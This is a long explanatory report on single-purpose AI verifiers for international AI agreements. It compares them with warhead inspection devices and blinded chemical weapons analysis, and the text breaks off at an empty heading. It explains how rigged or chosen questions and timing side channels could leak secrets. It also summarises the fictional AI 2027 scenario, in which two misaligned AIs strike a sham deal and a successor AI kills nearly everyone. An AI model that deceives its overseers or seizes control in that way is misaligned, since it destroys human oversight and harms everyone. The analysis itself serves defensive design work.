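# Single-purpose AI verifiers with restricted outputs: designs, costs and pressure to expand

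## What a narrow AI verifier is and why its scope may grow

An AI verifier is a computer system that examines one party's secret data and tells another party whether the first has kept an agreed rule. The idea comes from arms control and computer security. People who work on agreements about AI have adopted it because AI developers closely guard their models, code and training data, and because rivals are unlikely to sign an agreement that nobody can check. A verifier is narrow if its builders decide before it runs what it may look for and what it may reveal. Such verifiers exist only as proposals for use between states.

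Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing that goes into any one AI model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip), bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³, and requires monitoring of every run above 10²². Each government would want to know that the other keeps to these limits. But neither would open its models to the other, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model.

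A human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms suggests some such tools. Data centres could log what their chips do, trusted hardware could re-run a sample of that work, and sensors could sort workloads by power draw and bandwidth. But somebody then has to go through the logs, and will remember any secrets in them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes this the main argument for using machines instead, because programmers can write code that neither remembers nor transmits anything beyond what the job requires.

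*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party being examined, which holds the secrets and claims to comply, perhaps falsely. The verifier is the party that checks the claim, or the system that checks on its behalf. In the training example, each state plays both roles, so each has reason to want a verifier that works and to fear one that sees too much.

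### The five limits

A narrow verifier would work under five limits:

- It answers one fixed question, such as whether any logged training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP. This prevents the other side from fishing for unrelated secrets.
- It releases only a few bits. A plain yes or no is one bit, too small to carry out a chip design or a model. The agreed maximum, per check and in total, is its output budget.
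- It is non-agentic: it answers without pursuing goals, choosing further steps or acting on the world. A fault in it can then produce a wrong answer but no wrong action.
- Both sides can inspect it, which makes it hard for either to hide a back door.
- It deletes the prover's data after each check and carries nothing over to the next, a property that engineers call being stateless. No archive builds up for a thief or a later government to use.

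Warhead inspection devices that show only a red or green light work on the same principle, and so do proposals for data-centre audits that release only a verdict. The limits can conflict, though. Harack notes that the verifying side may need to keep its test questions secret. A prover who knows them in detail can train a model to pass, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge. The prover can then inspect the program but not all of its test questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover then rely on the other protections, since a pass-or-fail result can reveal little secret information and the approved program could let a test run a model but not read its weights.

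Inspection is also less informative when the verifier is a neural network. Harack writes that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose, which is true of ordinary software of modest size. With a neural network, both sides can confirm that the same weights are running, but nobody can yet tell from the weights how the network will judge an unusual case.

### What a one-bit answer can leak

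The length of an answer limits how much information it can reveal. An answer of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. One bit can distinguish two cases, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. N such answers release at most N × k bits in total.

This ceiling protects very well against the theft of a whole model. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a verifier that gave 10,000 one-bit verdicts a day would need 800 million days, or about 2.2 million years, to leak them all, even if someone had rigged every verdict to do so. The ceiling protects small secrets far less well. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 256 verdicts, which take about 37 minutes at the same rate. A spy who already has an encrypted copy of the model may need only that key.

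Honest verdicts can also leak information if the questioner is free to choose the questions. Someone can find an unknown whole number between one and a million by asking whether it is above 500,000, then halving the remaining range with each new question. Twenty questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If a treaty fixes the training threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, an honest verdict shows only which side of the line a training run fell on. But if the verifying state can set a new threshold for each check, ten honest verdicts can locate the size of a run anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP to within 1 per cent. Each check would look like the one in the treaty, but together they would reveal a figure of value to an intelligence service.

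When violations are rare, an honest answer to a fixed question tells the other side very little. If a fraction p of checks finds a violation, the average information in a verdict is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. For one violation in 1,000 checks, this is about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always the expected one. The prover can use this to guard against leaks by counting reported violations. Someone smuggling out the 256-bit key while keeping reported violations down to one in 1,000 would need more than 22,000 answers, which takes over two days instead of 37 minutes, and a sudden run of violations would stand out. Baker and colleagues add that a prover who knows which tests will run may be able to work out the expected results beforehand and compare them with what actually leaves the building.

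All of these calculations assume that only the verdict gets out. If the system can choose whether to reply after one second or two, the delay carries an extra bit. Even with such side channels closed, an output budget that caps only the length of each answer is incomplete, because the number of questions and who picks them matter as much.

### Structured transparency and the right to change the question

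Who picks the questions is a matter of governance, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for discussing it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset standards for who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

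The original scheme divides the problem into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which lets the post office handle the letter without reading it. Output privacy is the writer's decision to omit sensitive details so that the reader cannot infer them. Input verification is the signature, and output verification is the wax seal. Flow governance is a safe with a combination lock around the whole delivery. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the scheme to AI and repeated its warning that privacy alone can leave the recipient unable to trust what arrives.

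Much of the trust in an AI verifier depends on two technologies, hashes and trusted execution environments (TEEs). A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A prover who hands over the hash of a training log cannot later substitute a different log without detection, and the hash does not reveal the log's contents. A TEE is a sealed area of a processor that shields data from the machine's owner and can produce a signed report, called an attestation, of which code it runs. *LLMs as trusted mediators* presents attestation as a way to trust hardware and code in place of a person or organisation. Harack considers confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside such sealed areas, probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

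None of this settles flow governance, which Trask and colleagues treat as a separate question. Even when the other four parts are in order, someone may have the authority to modify the flow. An attestation proves which program ran, so if the authorised people approve a broader program next year, its attestation will be just as valid. Trask and colleagues use a safe-deposit box with several keys as a physical model of shared control. Its digital counterpart is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs and can jointly control what is calculated.

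Draft treaties already contain rules that would determine how the parties could widen a verifier's scope. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China acts by unanimous consensus, so either could block a new question. Article III of the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a conference of all parties revise the annexes when an executive council recommends it. If the verifier's question is in an annex, the parties could widen it without negotiating a new treaty.

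There is a good reason to allow changes to the question a verifier answers. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and they want regulators to reassess thresholds periodically. MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also accepts that advances in AI would make it less effective. A question that can never be changed becomes outdated within years, but if it can be changed, the limit on the verifier's scope is only as strong as the procedure for changing it.

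### Why a useful verifier might gather authority

Scope creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond what the parties first agreed. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a verifier could come to answer new questions, give more detailed answers, store more data or keep it for longer, serve more users, or gain the power to act on what it finds.

Verifiers gain new questions and new users because, once governments have paid for a secure one, giving it another job is cheaper than building a second. Harack lists this among the benefits, since a single set of verification tools could demonstrate compliance with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, and could serve regulators, customers and states that import AI. Pressure for more detailed answers starts with the first "no". A government told that its rival has broken the treaty will ask which run broke it, when and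 by how much. A one-page answer of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, can hold as many bits as 16,000 yes-or-no verdicts. A dispute over that answer then gives both sides a reason to keep the data so it can be checked again.

A verifier can gain the power to act because its findings are uncertain. Baker and colleagues describe escalating steps for ambiguous findings, in which the verifying party asks for clarification, investigates, demands more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and eventually demands that computing clusters pause or imposes partial penalties. A one-bit system is little help with most of these steps. Chips that refuse to run forbidden workloads would skip them altogether, because they check compliance and enforce the rule at the same time.

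The broadest designs drop several limits from the start. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire to answer set questions and that deletes the data afterwards. But the auditor also writes a report and asks to see whatever seems important and missing, which makes it an inspector agent, an AI that decides for itself which secrets to examine. More ambitious versions might send robots to visit offices and interview staff. The text also describes possible AI arbitrators that carry out their own rulings where possible, by releasing money from escrow or imposing penalties, and that become over time "ambient infrastructure for coordination and governance". It presents this as a hope, although it warns at length about abuse. A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter argues that once parties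 trust the intermediary, deals that nobody would have attempted become possible, and the tool that helped people coordinate turns into infrastructure that replaces their coordination.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, takes this to its extreme. The United States and China replace their rival superintelligences with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. According to a side note, a treaty-bound successor is attractive because it would hunt down any data centre that either side had hidden. The deal is a sham between two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 eventually kills nearly everyone. The scenario is weak evidence about narrow verifiers, because Consensus-1 is a general superintelligence that runs national infrastructure from its first day and is never limited to yes-or-no answers. But it does show why verification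 can seem to require control, since the best way to be sure that nobody cheats is to give the verifier control of everything that could be used to cheat.

Some proposals deliberately combine monitoring with enforcement. *Treaty-Following AI* treats AI agents bound to a treaty as a "self-executing" way to commit to it. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that monitors and halts AI development. States would keep their own off-switches to guard against tyranny by that body.

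Baker and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that authority must accumulate in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear commitments, but it leaves enforcement to other states, referring apparent breaches to them mainly through the UN Security Council. So a verifier can be valuable without the power to punish. They do not expect this separation to last without safeguards, since unrestrained verification could "centralize information and power". They recommend that any enforcement need the approval of several parties, and they describe a licensing scheme for chips in which the verifying side can see every licence but cannot veto any.

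Trask and colleagues are hopeful for a different reason. Oversight usually creates a better-informed overseer whom someone must then oversee, and they think privacy technology can prevent this by letting small actors audit data they never see. They add that the tools are morally neutral and that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. The unanimity rule raises the same question, because a veto for each of two governments stops either from turning the verifier against the other but does not protect a company or smaller state whose data both want to examine next.

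## Warhead inspection devices that show only a red or green light

In the late 1980s, long before anyone proposed a verifier with very short answers for AI, American government scientists began work on such verifiers to check the dismantling of nuclear warheads. In such an inspection, one state (the host, or prover) presents a closed container and declares that it holds a plutonium component from a warhead. An inspector from another state or an international body (the verifier) has to confirm this without looking inside.

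The check is possible because each isotope of plutonium (a variant with its own atomic weight) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector outside the container can count the rays at each energy and produce a spectrum that would satisfy the inspector. But the spectrum depends on the object's composition, mass and shape, so an expert could work out parts of the weapon's design from it. Nuclear-armed states guard those details closely, and Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help anyone else acquire the bomb. The host therefore cannot show the inspector the spectrum.

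### The Trilateral Initiative's device

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to solve this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium and uranium that the two states had released from their weapons programmes. Shea, who headed the IAEA office that ran the project, recounts the work in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything classified, and found none. So they decided to let sensitive instruments take unrestricted measurements behind an information barrier, equipment that shows only an agreed, much simpler result.

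*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes three properties, or attributes, that the barrier would test. The container must hold plutonium. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, as it is in American and Russian weapons. This limit excludes the plutonium that ordinary power reactors produce. The mass of plutonium must exceed a threshold, which the parties had not yet set in 2001 and expected to vary with the stock under inspection.

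The planned device, the AVNG, would hold the container in a shielded enclosure with two instruments. A germanium detector measures gamma-ray energies precisely, and a neutron counter picks out neutrons that arrive together, which mostly come from splitting nuclei. One computer looks for plutonium's gamma rays and compares the strength of those from plutonium-240 and plutonium-239, which determines the first two attributes. Estimating the mass takes both instruments. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239, so the neutron count mainly indicates how much plutonium-240 is present, and the gamma-ray ratio then gives the amount of plutonium-239. If the neutrons implied 30 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 were 0.06, the container would hold 500 grams of plutonium-239, or about 530 grams of both together. A final stage compares the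 results with the thresholds and passes only yes or no to the display.

Under the specification, everything before that final stage is secret. The computers have no hard drives. They run programs from chips that nobody can rewrite and keep measurements in memory that goes blank without power. Operators can only press a few switches, and data barriers let signals travel in only one direction. If anyone breaks into the system while it is measuring a classified object, a "security watchdog" circuit cuts the power, which erases the data. These measures are a physical version of the stateless design proposed for AI verifiers.

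American engineers built two prototypes. They showed the first at a Trilateral workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second to a Russian delegation the following summer. The second tested six attributes, adding the age of the plutonium, its symmetry and the absence of plutonium oxide to those the first had tested. Langner and colleagues present the added tests as proof that information barriers are versatile. They are also an early sign of how easily a verifier's tests can multiply, since each new attribute added only one more yes or no to the display.

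### Why the thresholds must be fixed in advance

If an inspector could reset the mass threshold and measure again, they could soon find the exact mass by halving the possible range each time. The same method would reveal the size of a training run. A host who could choose the threshold after the measurement could make any object pass. Both sides therefore need the agreement to set the threshold before the first container arrives.

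The mass threshold also reveals something about the weapon. At the 2000 demonstration, the United States could safely use a threshold of 500 grams because it had already made public that every plutonium pit in its weapons, the core that starts the explosion, contains at least that much. A threshold closer to the real mass would exclude more false objects but tell the inspector more about the weapon, so the host's need for secrecy limits how strict the test can be.

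### Two parties who must trust the same box

When the light turns green, the host must be sure that the device has revealed nothing else, even by accident or during a fault. The inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has not hidden a switch that turns it green on command. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the field calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two checks conflict. An inspector would gain most confidence from taking the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has processed secret information and the host has good reason to keep it.

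The Trilateral engineers gave the AVNG two modes to ease this conflict. In open mode, with unclassified plutonium inside, the inspector can see all the raw data and check that the machine works. In secure mode, only the yes-or-no answers come out. The security circuits share only a power supply with the measuring equipment, so that equipment receives no signal about which mode it is in and should behave the same way in both. The weakness is that the inspector can test the machine only with unclassified objects, which Langner and colleagues concede may be quite unlike the items that matter.

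Secrecy also made the machines hard to repair. Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. They suggested adding a private display that would show error codes only to the host, behind a data barrier to reassure the inspector that the host was not tampering. They also discussed splitting the detector signals so that the host could use the same expensive instruments for its own accounting. Both ideas addressed practical problems, but each would have given the device another output or another user.

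### Attempts at hardware that both sides can check

The United Kingdom and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported a first field test in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway where Norway played the nuclear power and the United Kingdom played the state without nuclear weapons. An early version recognised only cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapons material. The later one tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed limit.

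Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered unit made from standard commercial parts. The team tested it in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotopic ratios. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the unit again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments still call the unit a research tool. In their experience, proving to both sides that equipment is genuine, and guarding it against tampering afterwards, is elaborate and slow.

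A group at Princeton University published its designs for anyone to inspect. Its first device, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), used a commercial circuit board that ran Linux. All the software was open source, but the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary. Kütt and Glaser found that most earlier projects also fell short of their intentions. Nearly all the teams praised simplicity, yet one American device, the successor to the six-attribute prototype, ran on Windows XP.

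Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, for the second version, IBX II. Enthusiasts have mapped all 4,237 transistors in its 6502 processor, whereas a modern chip has billions. The processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined this kind of warhead inspection, so its designers could not have planned a back door for one. Such a small computer also leaves little room to hide a back door in software.

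IBX II does not test for attributes. It compares the object with a template, a measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. The computer counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into twelve broad bins, and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the object and Tᵢ is the count for the template. A bin with 120 counts where the template has 100 adds 4 to the total, while a bin with 105 adds only 0.25. The object passes if the total stays below a limit that the parties negotiate beforehand. In tests with laboratory sources, the machine picked up subtle differences in two to three minutes. The price of this method is that somebody has to store the template, which is itself secret.

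The age of the design does not prove that the chip in the machine is an unaltered 6502. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, add that an old computer still runs stored software, which somebody must authenticate. Their device has no software. It is built from about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each about a centimetre across, so that inspectors can X-ray them or break them open one by one. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of these parts.

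The device fires neutrons at the object. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only during a set window of a few millionths of a second. It makes one count at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and another at an energy where it does not, and a row of small lights shows each total. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

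Changing what the circuit measures requires physically adjusting it. Kowitt and colleagues count this as a loss of flexibility, but it also makes the verifier harder to expand unnoticed. Keeping the settings fixed also helps protect the spectrum that the device is meant to withhold. When they moved the counting window step by step across one of tungsten's absorption energies, the counts reproduced the curve that a digital instrument had recorded, rebuilding part of that spectrum. They suggest this scanning as a possible improvement, since a full curve is harder to fake than a single ratio.

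Kowitt and colleagues do not claim to have solved the trust problem. Someone could tamper with even a simple component during manufacture or shipping, and their checks do not yet cover the detector, the cables or the neutron source. They point to a procedure in which the inspecting side supplies n copies of the equipment and the host takes apart all but two, which are then used. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This formula appears to assume that cheating requires both remaining copies to be doctored. If one doctored copy is enough to leak a secret, it would go undetected one time in five when ten copies are supplied.

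Ordinary modern electronics are even harder to check. Kowitt and colleagues judge that current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, from Sandia National Laboratories, says the central problem is the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate. Kütt and Glaser conclude that almost thirty years of research have produced no viable and widely accepted system. An AI verifier cannot run on an older computer such as the Apple IIe because it needs the kind of processor that nobody can fully check, so some data-centre designs rely on redundant computers instead.

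### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding the problem by never recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory and described the work in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

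The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so a second exposure adds to the first. Suppose the parties agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per tube, and a tube placed behind a genuine warhead would collect 500. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes that tube to neutrons until it holds 700. The host prepares every other tube in the same way, so after the inspection of a genuine warhead they all hold about 1,200, regardless of how much of the warhead stood in front of them. The inspector sees the same result as if the neutrons had passed through empty air. The counts vary randomly by about 35 either way, but this reveals nothing about the warhead because the variation is the same size for every tube.

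The inspector must also make sure that the host has not prepared the tubes to suit a fake. The host therefore hands over one set of tubes for each item, including a reference item that the inspector trusts, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. If a host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with a set of tubes made to match each, every set will match only if the inspector happens to give the reference its own set, a chance of one in ten. If the measurement also has a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, the host escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. Repeating the test lowers this figure. A failed trick also reveals some of the host's secrets, because the mismatch leaves traces of the objects on the tubes.

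Philippe and colleagues used blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads and did not test plutonium or uranium. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, and the test detected three of the four fakes beyond reasonable doubt. The fourth, with one steel cube changed to aluminium, produced a deviation that a genuine item would show about once in 77 tests, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated testing for such cases. Until the exposure ends, the prepared tubes hold a negative image of the warhead, so the host has to cover them. Errors in the measurements used to make that image could also leak information when many items go through the same process, unless the host first takes enough measurements to make those errors very small.

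In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead placed a filter of undisclosed composition in the neutron beam. The inspector compares two scrambled measurements and can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter. Kowitt and colleagues put a similar foil in front of their analogue device, so the host still has some protection if the circuit fails.

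*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that all these comparisons depend on the reference warhead, or template, being genuine. The usual solution is to let the inspector pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile and watch it continuously from then on. If the host can swap that warhead for a fake, other fakes that match it will pass the test.

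### What the inspector gives up

An attribute test passes any object that has the required attributes. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium of sufficient mass would pass the Trilateral Initiative's three tests as readily as a warhead component. If a component held 4 kilograms and the threshold were 500 grams, a host could cut it into seven lumps and get seven green lights from one warhead's plutonium.

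Shea reports that the parties considered verifying that items really were warheads or named components, but decided to check only that the containers held classified forms of the material. That was enough for their purpose of putting plutonium permanently out of military use, whether it was a lump or a warhead part. The same test would be badly inadequate for a treaty that limits the number of warheads.

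Templates are stricter, but fakes may still pass. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, simulated attacks on both Princeton devices and on a template system from Sandia, using reactor-grade plutonium and various mixtures of other radioactive materials. They found that many gamma-ray signatures are not unique and may be possible to imitate. They also found that systems with few energy bins cope poorly with warheads of different ages. Using few bins keeps a device simple and limits the information it records, but that limit also causes this weakness. Lucke, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2026), in *Mimicking Nuclear Warhead Signatures via Shielding of Radioactive Material*, still described uniqueness as a challenge.

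According to *Simulating the Passive Neutron and Gamma Signatures of Containerized Nuclear Warheads* (2023), neutron counters like the one the AVNG uses for its mass test cannot be expected to give correct results for assembled warheads, because the surrounding materials change the neutron signal. They suit components already removed from a warhead, so the inspector must establish by other means where the components came from.

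Inspectors make up for a narrow device with other kinds of evidence. Shea describes seals on every container, a monitored perimeter around the plant that would convert the plutonium for use as reactor fuel, and a yearly visit to look for hidden stocks. In a British–Norwegian exercise in 2010, the inspectors did not have enough of this other evidence. The host would not discuss how the container was built or hand over building plans, and the inspectors could not tell whether someone might trick the radiation detector. They left without a workable inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom came to believe that the parties need to exchange a large amount of background information, and that a verification system can rest on several elements that are each weak alone. Limiting the device to a one-bit answer therefore moves some of the host's exposure to the rest of the inspection.

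### Why no treaty has used one

Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. Under past treaties, Washington and Moscow counted and destroyed missiles and bombers instead. Their number is a fair measure of what a state can launch, and an inspector can look at them without learning how a warhead works.

The Trilateral Initiative came closest to putting such devices into use. In late 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) described a project that was moving from testing concepts to building systems for particular sites, with the United States and Russia near agreement on a model verification text. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and closed it, leaving each state free to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. Shea blames politics for this outcome. A separate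 agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away, the new Bush administration withdrew its support for a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and the Putin government was less keen than its predecessor.

The working group's final report found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from carrying out the task. The group had designed the system itself, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kütt and Glaser's view that no device has ever satisfied both a host and an inspector. The disagreement was never tested, because politics ended the project before either government had to rely on a green light. Scientists continued to work on the AVNG and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without ever counting warheads in storage.

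## Verifiers that check against a fixed list: chemical weapons inspections and Apple's photo scanning

Chemical weapons inspectors have routinely used an instrument with restricted output for years, whereas no government has yet relied on a warhead detector that shows only a red or green light. The inspectors' instrument analyses a sample from a factory and displays only the chemicals that appear on an agreed list. In 2021 Apple announced a system based on the same principle, which would look for known images of child sexual abuse among its customers' photos. Both systems only check whether something matches a list. Each new entry changes what they look for, even if the check itself stays the same for decades, so much depends on who can add entries.

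### Blinded analysis at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must account for. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry also needs. States declare the plants that handle these chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. At Schedule 2 plants, the treaty requires them to take samples and make sure that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present.

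A sample from a working reactor reveals much more than the answer to that question. Its by-products and impurities can show how a company makes its product, which competitors would like to know. The OPCW's main method of analysis, gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS), would normally show them all. *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) explains how it works. A gas chromatograph separates the compounds in about a millionth of a litre of the sample, so that they emerge one after another. A mass spectrometer then breaks up each compound and records the masses of the pieces, which form a characteristic pattern. Software compares this pattern with a library of reference patterns and scores the match out of 100. In the paper's example, two closely related nerve agents produce the same main fragments and differ only in small details, yet each scores 97 against its own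 reference.

In blinded mode, inspectors see the results only through a program called AMDIS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for the OPCW. AMDIS separates the patterns of the compounds in the mixture, searches for each one in the OPCW's Central Analytical Database, and displays only those it finds there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin that prepared American companies for sampling, gives the threshold for an identification as a score above 80 per cent. The final result shows only the chemical that the inspectors were targeting. The instrument can detect a chemical at one to ten parts per million, but it does not measure the amount.

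Under the procedures in the same bulletin, the company and its government have a say at nearly every step. They agree with the inspectors beforehand which chemicals the analysis will look for. Plant staff usually take the sample, at points the company has specified, and the inspectors split it into eight portions: two for analysis on site, four in reserve for outside laboratories, one for the host government and one in joint custody. The inspectors run a mixture of known chemicals before and after the samples to show that the instrument works. The host government's officials also propose that the company analyse a sample from the same point itself, so that it knows what the inspectors should find. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for AI.

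But the blinding comes late. In the bulletin's diagram, the instrument's data go into a computer's storage before AMDIS turns them into a result, so a full record of the sample exists and only software keeps the inspectors from reading it. The Trilateral Initiative's engineers chose computers without hard drives for the equivalent job. Here both sides have to trust a laptop, as they would have to trust a device that inspects warheads, though the stakes are lower. If anyone kept the record, it could be used for a purpose the company never agreed to, as happened with some contact-tracing data.

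States have nevertheless accepted the arrangement. When the OPCW began an eighteen-month trial in July 2006, inspectors had taken samples at Schedule 2 plants only a few times, at the request of the state concerned. Forman and Gregg counted 68 sampling missions to such plants by July 2014.

### What the database misses

A blinded instrument cannot report a weapon that is missing from its database. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, an account by a member of its laboratory, says this could happen even with a scheduled chemical. The schedules describe whole families of compounds by a general formula, but the software needs a measured fingerprint for each compound. One family that states added in 2019 allows carbon chains of up to ten atoms in several positions. Even counting only unbranched chains, that family has more than 6,000 compounds, while the entire database held about 5,000 in 2014. A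 close relative of a listed agent may still produce a pattern similar enough to be reported, but this is not reliable.

The database also has to keep up with new chemicals. Forman and Gregg note that chemists had registered more than 110 million substances since the schedules were drafted in 1993, and were adding about 15,000 a day. GC-MS cannot analyse some known poisons, such as ricin, which is a protein, and saxitoxin, so inspectors carry single-use kits for these, which resemble pregnancy tests.

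Blinded mode also prevents analysts from comparing a sample with large commercial libraries and noticing, for example, an odd waste product that hints at undeclared work. The OPCW laboratory's account lists blinded analysis as a limitation because it can keep chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. Blinded analysis also requires inspectors to use a bulky machine that takes a long time to set up. In 2014, the handheld infrared and laser instruments and a battery-powered GC-MS had no restricted mode.

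According to the same account, false positives are the most serious problem because a wrong result can lead to a dispute between governments. A blinded display makes an error harder to investigate because it hides the rest of the evidence. If a result is in doubt, at least two independent laboratories can repeat the analysis on the reserved portions of the sample, but US law forbids sending samples from US plants to any laboratory abroad.

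When a state alleges an attack, investigators can look for any chemical, including those not on the list. After the attack in Syria on 21 August 2013, a United Nations team collected samples within eight days, and four outside laboratories, which found sarin, had sent their preliminary findings by 10 September. This wider power has its own trigger and rules, so investigating an attack doesn't require removing the blinding at ordinary factories. That reduces some of the pressure to expand the routine instrument.

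### How the Novichok agents reached the schedules

In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury at the end of June led to a death. OPCW experts identified the chemical and confirmed that it was on none of the treaty's schedules. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, because the treaty's ban does not depend on the schedules. But a blinded instrument that reported only scheduled chemicals would have missed it.

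The treaty lets its members change the schedules by a shorter route than an ordinary amendment, as the texts in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) show. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents on 16 October 2018. The OPCW's Director-General sent every member state the proposal, then an evaluation in December. The Executive Council, a body of 41 states, recommended adoption on 14 January 2019. The change would have passed without a further vote if no state had objected within 90 days, but one did, so the decision went to the annual conference of all the members.

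Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal, which also met an objection. The four governments held talks, and in September 2019 Russia dropped one of the five groups of chemicals from its proposal. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. These were the first additions to the list since the treaty took effect, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list*.

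The process took thirteen months from the first proposal and more than twenty from the attack. Throughout, every member knew what the others wanted to add and could object. The database then needed new entries, each of which requires reference data, approval by a panel of scientists called the Validation Group, and then approval by the Executive Council. OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025) shows the panel still approving chemical fingerprints for more than two dozen members of one Novichok family in September 2025. An American chaired that meeting and a Russian coordinated the reviewers of mass spectrometry data, seven years after an attack that Britain blamed on Russia.

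### Unscheduled chemicals and the right to refuse

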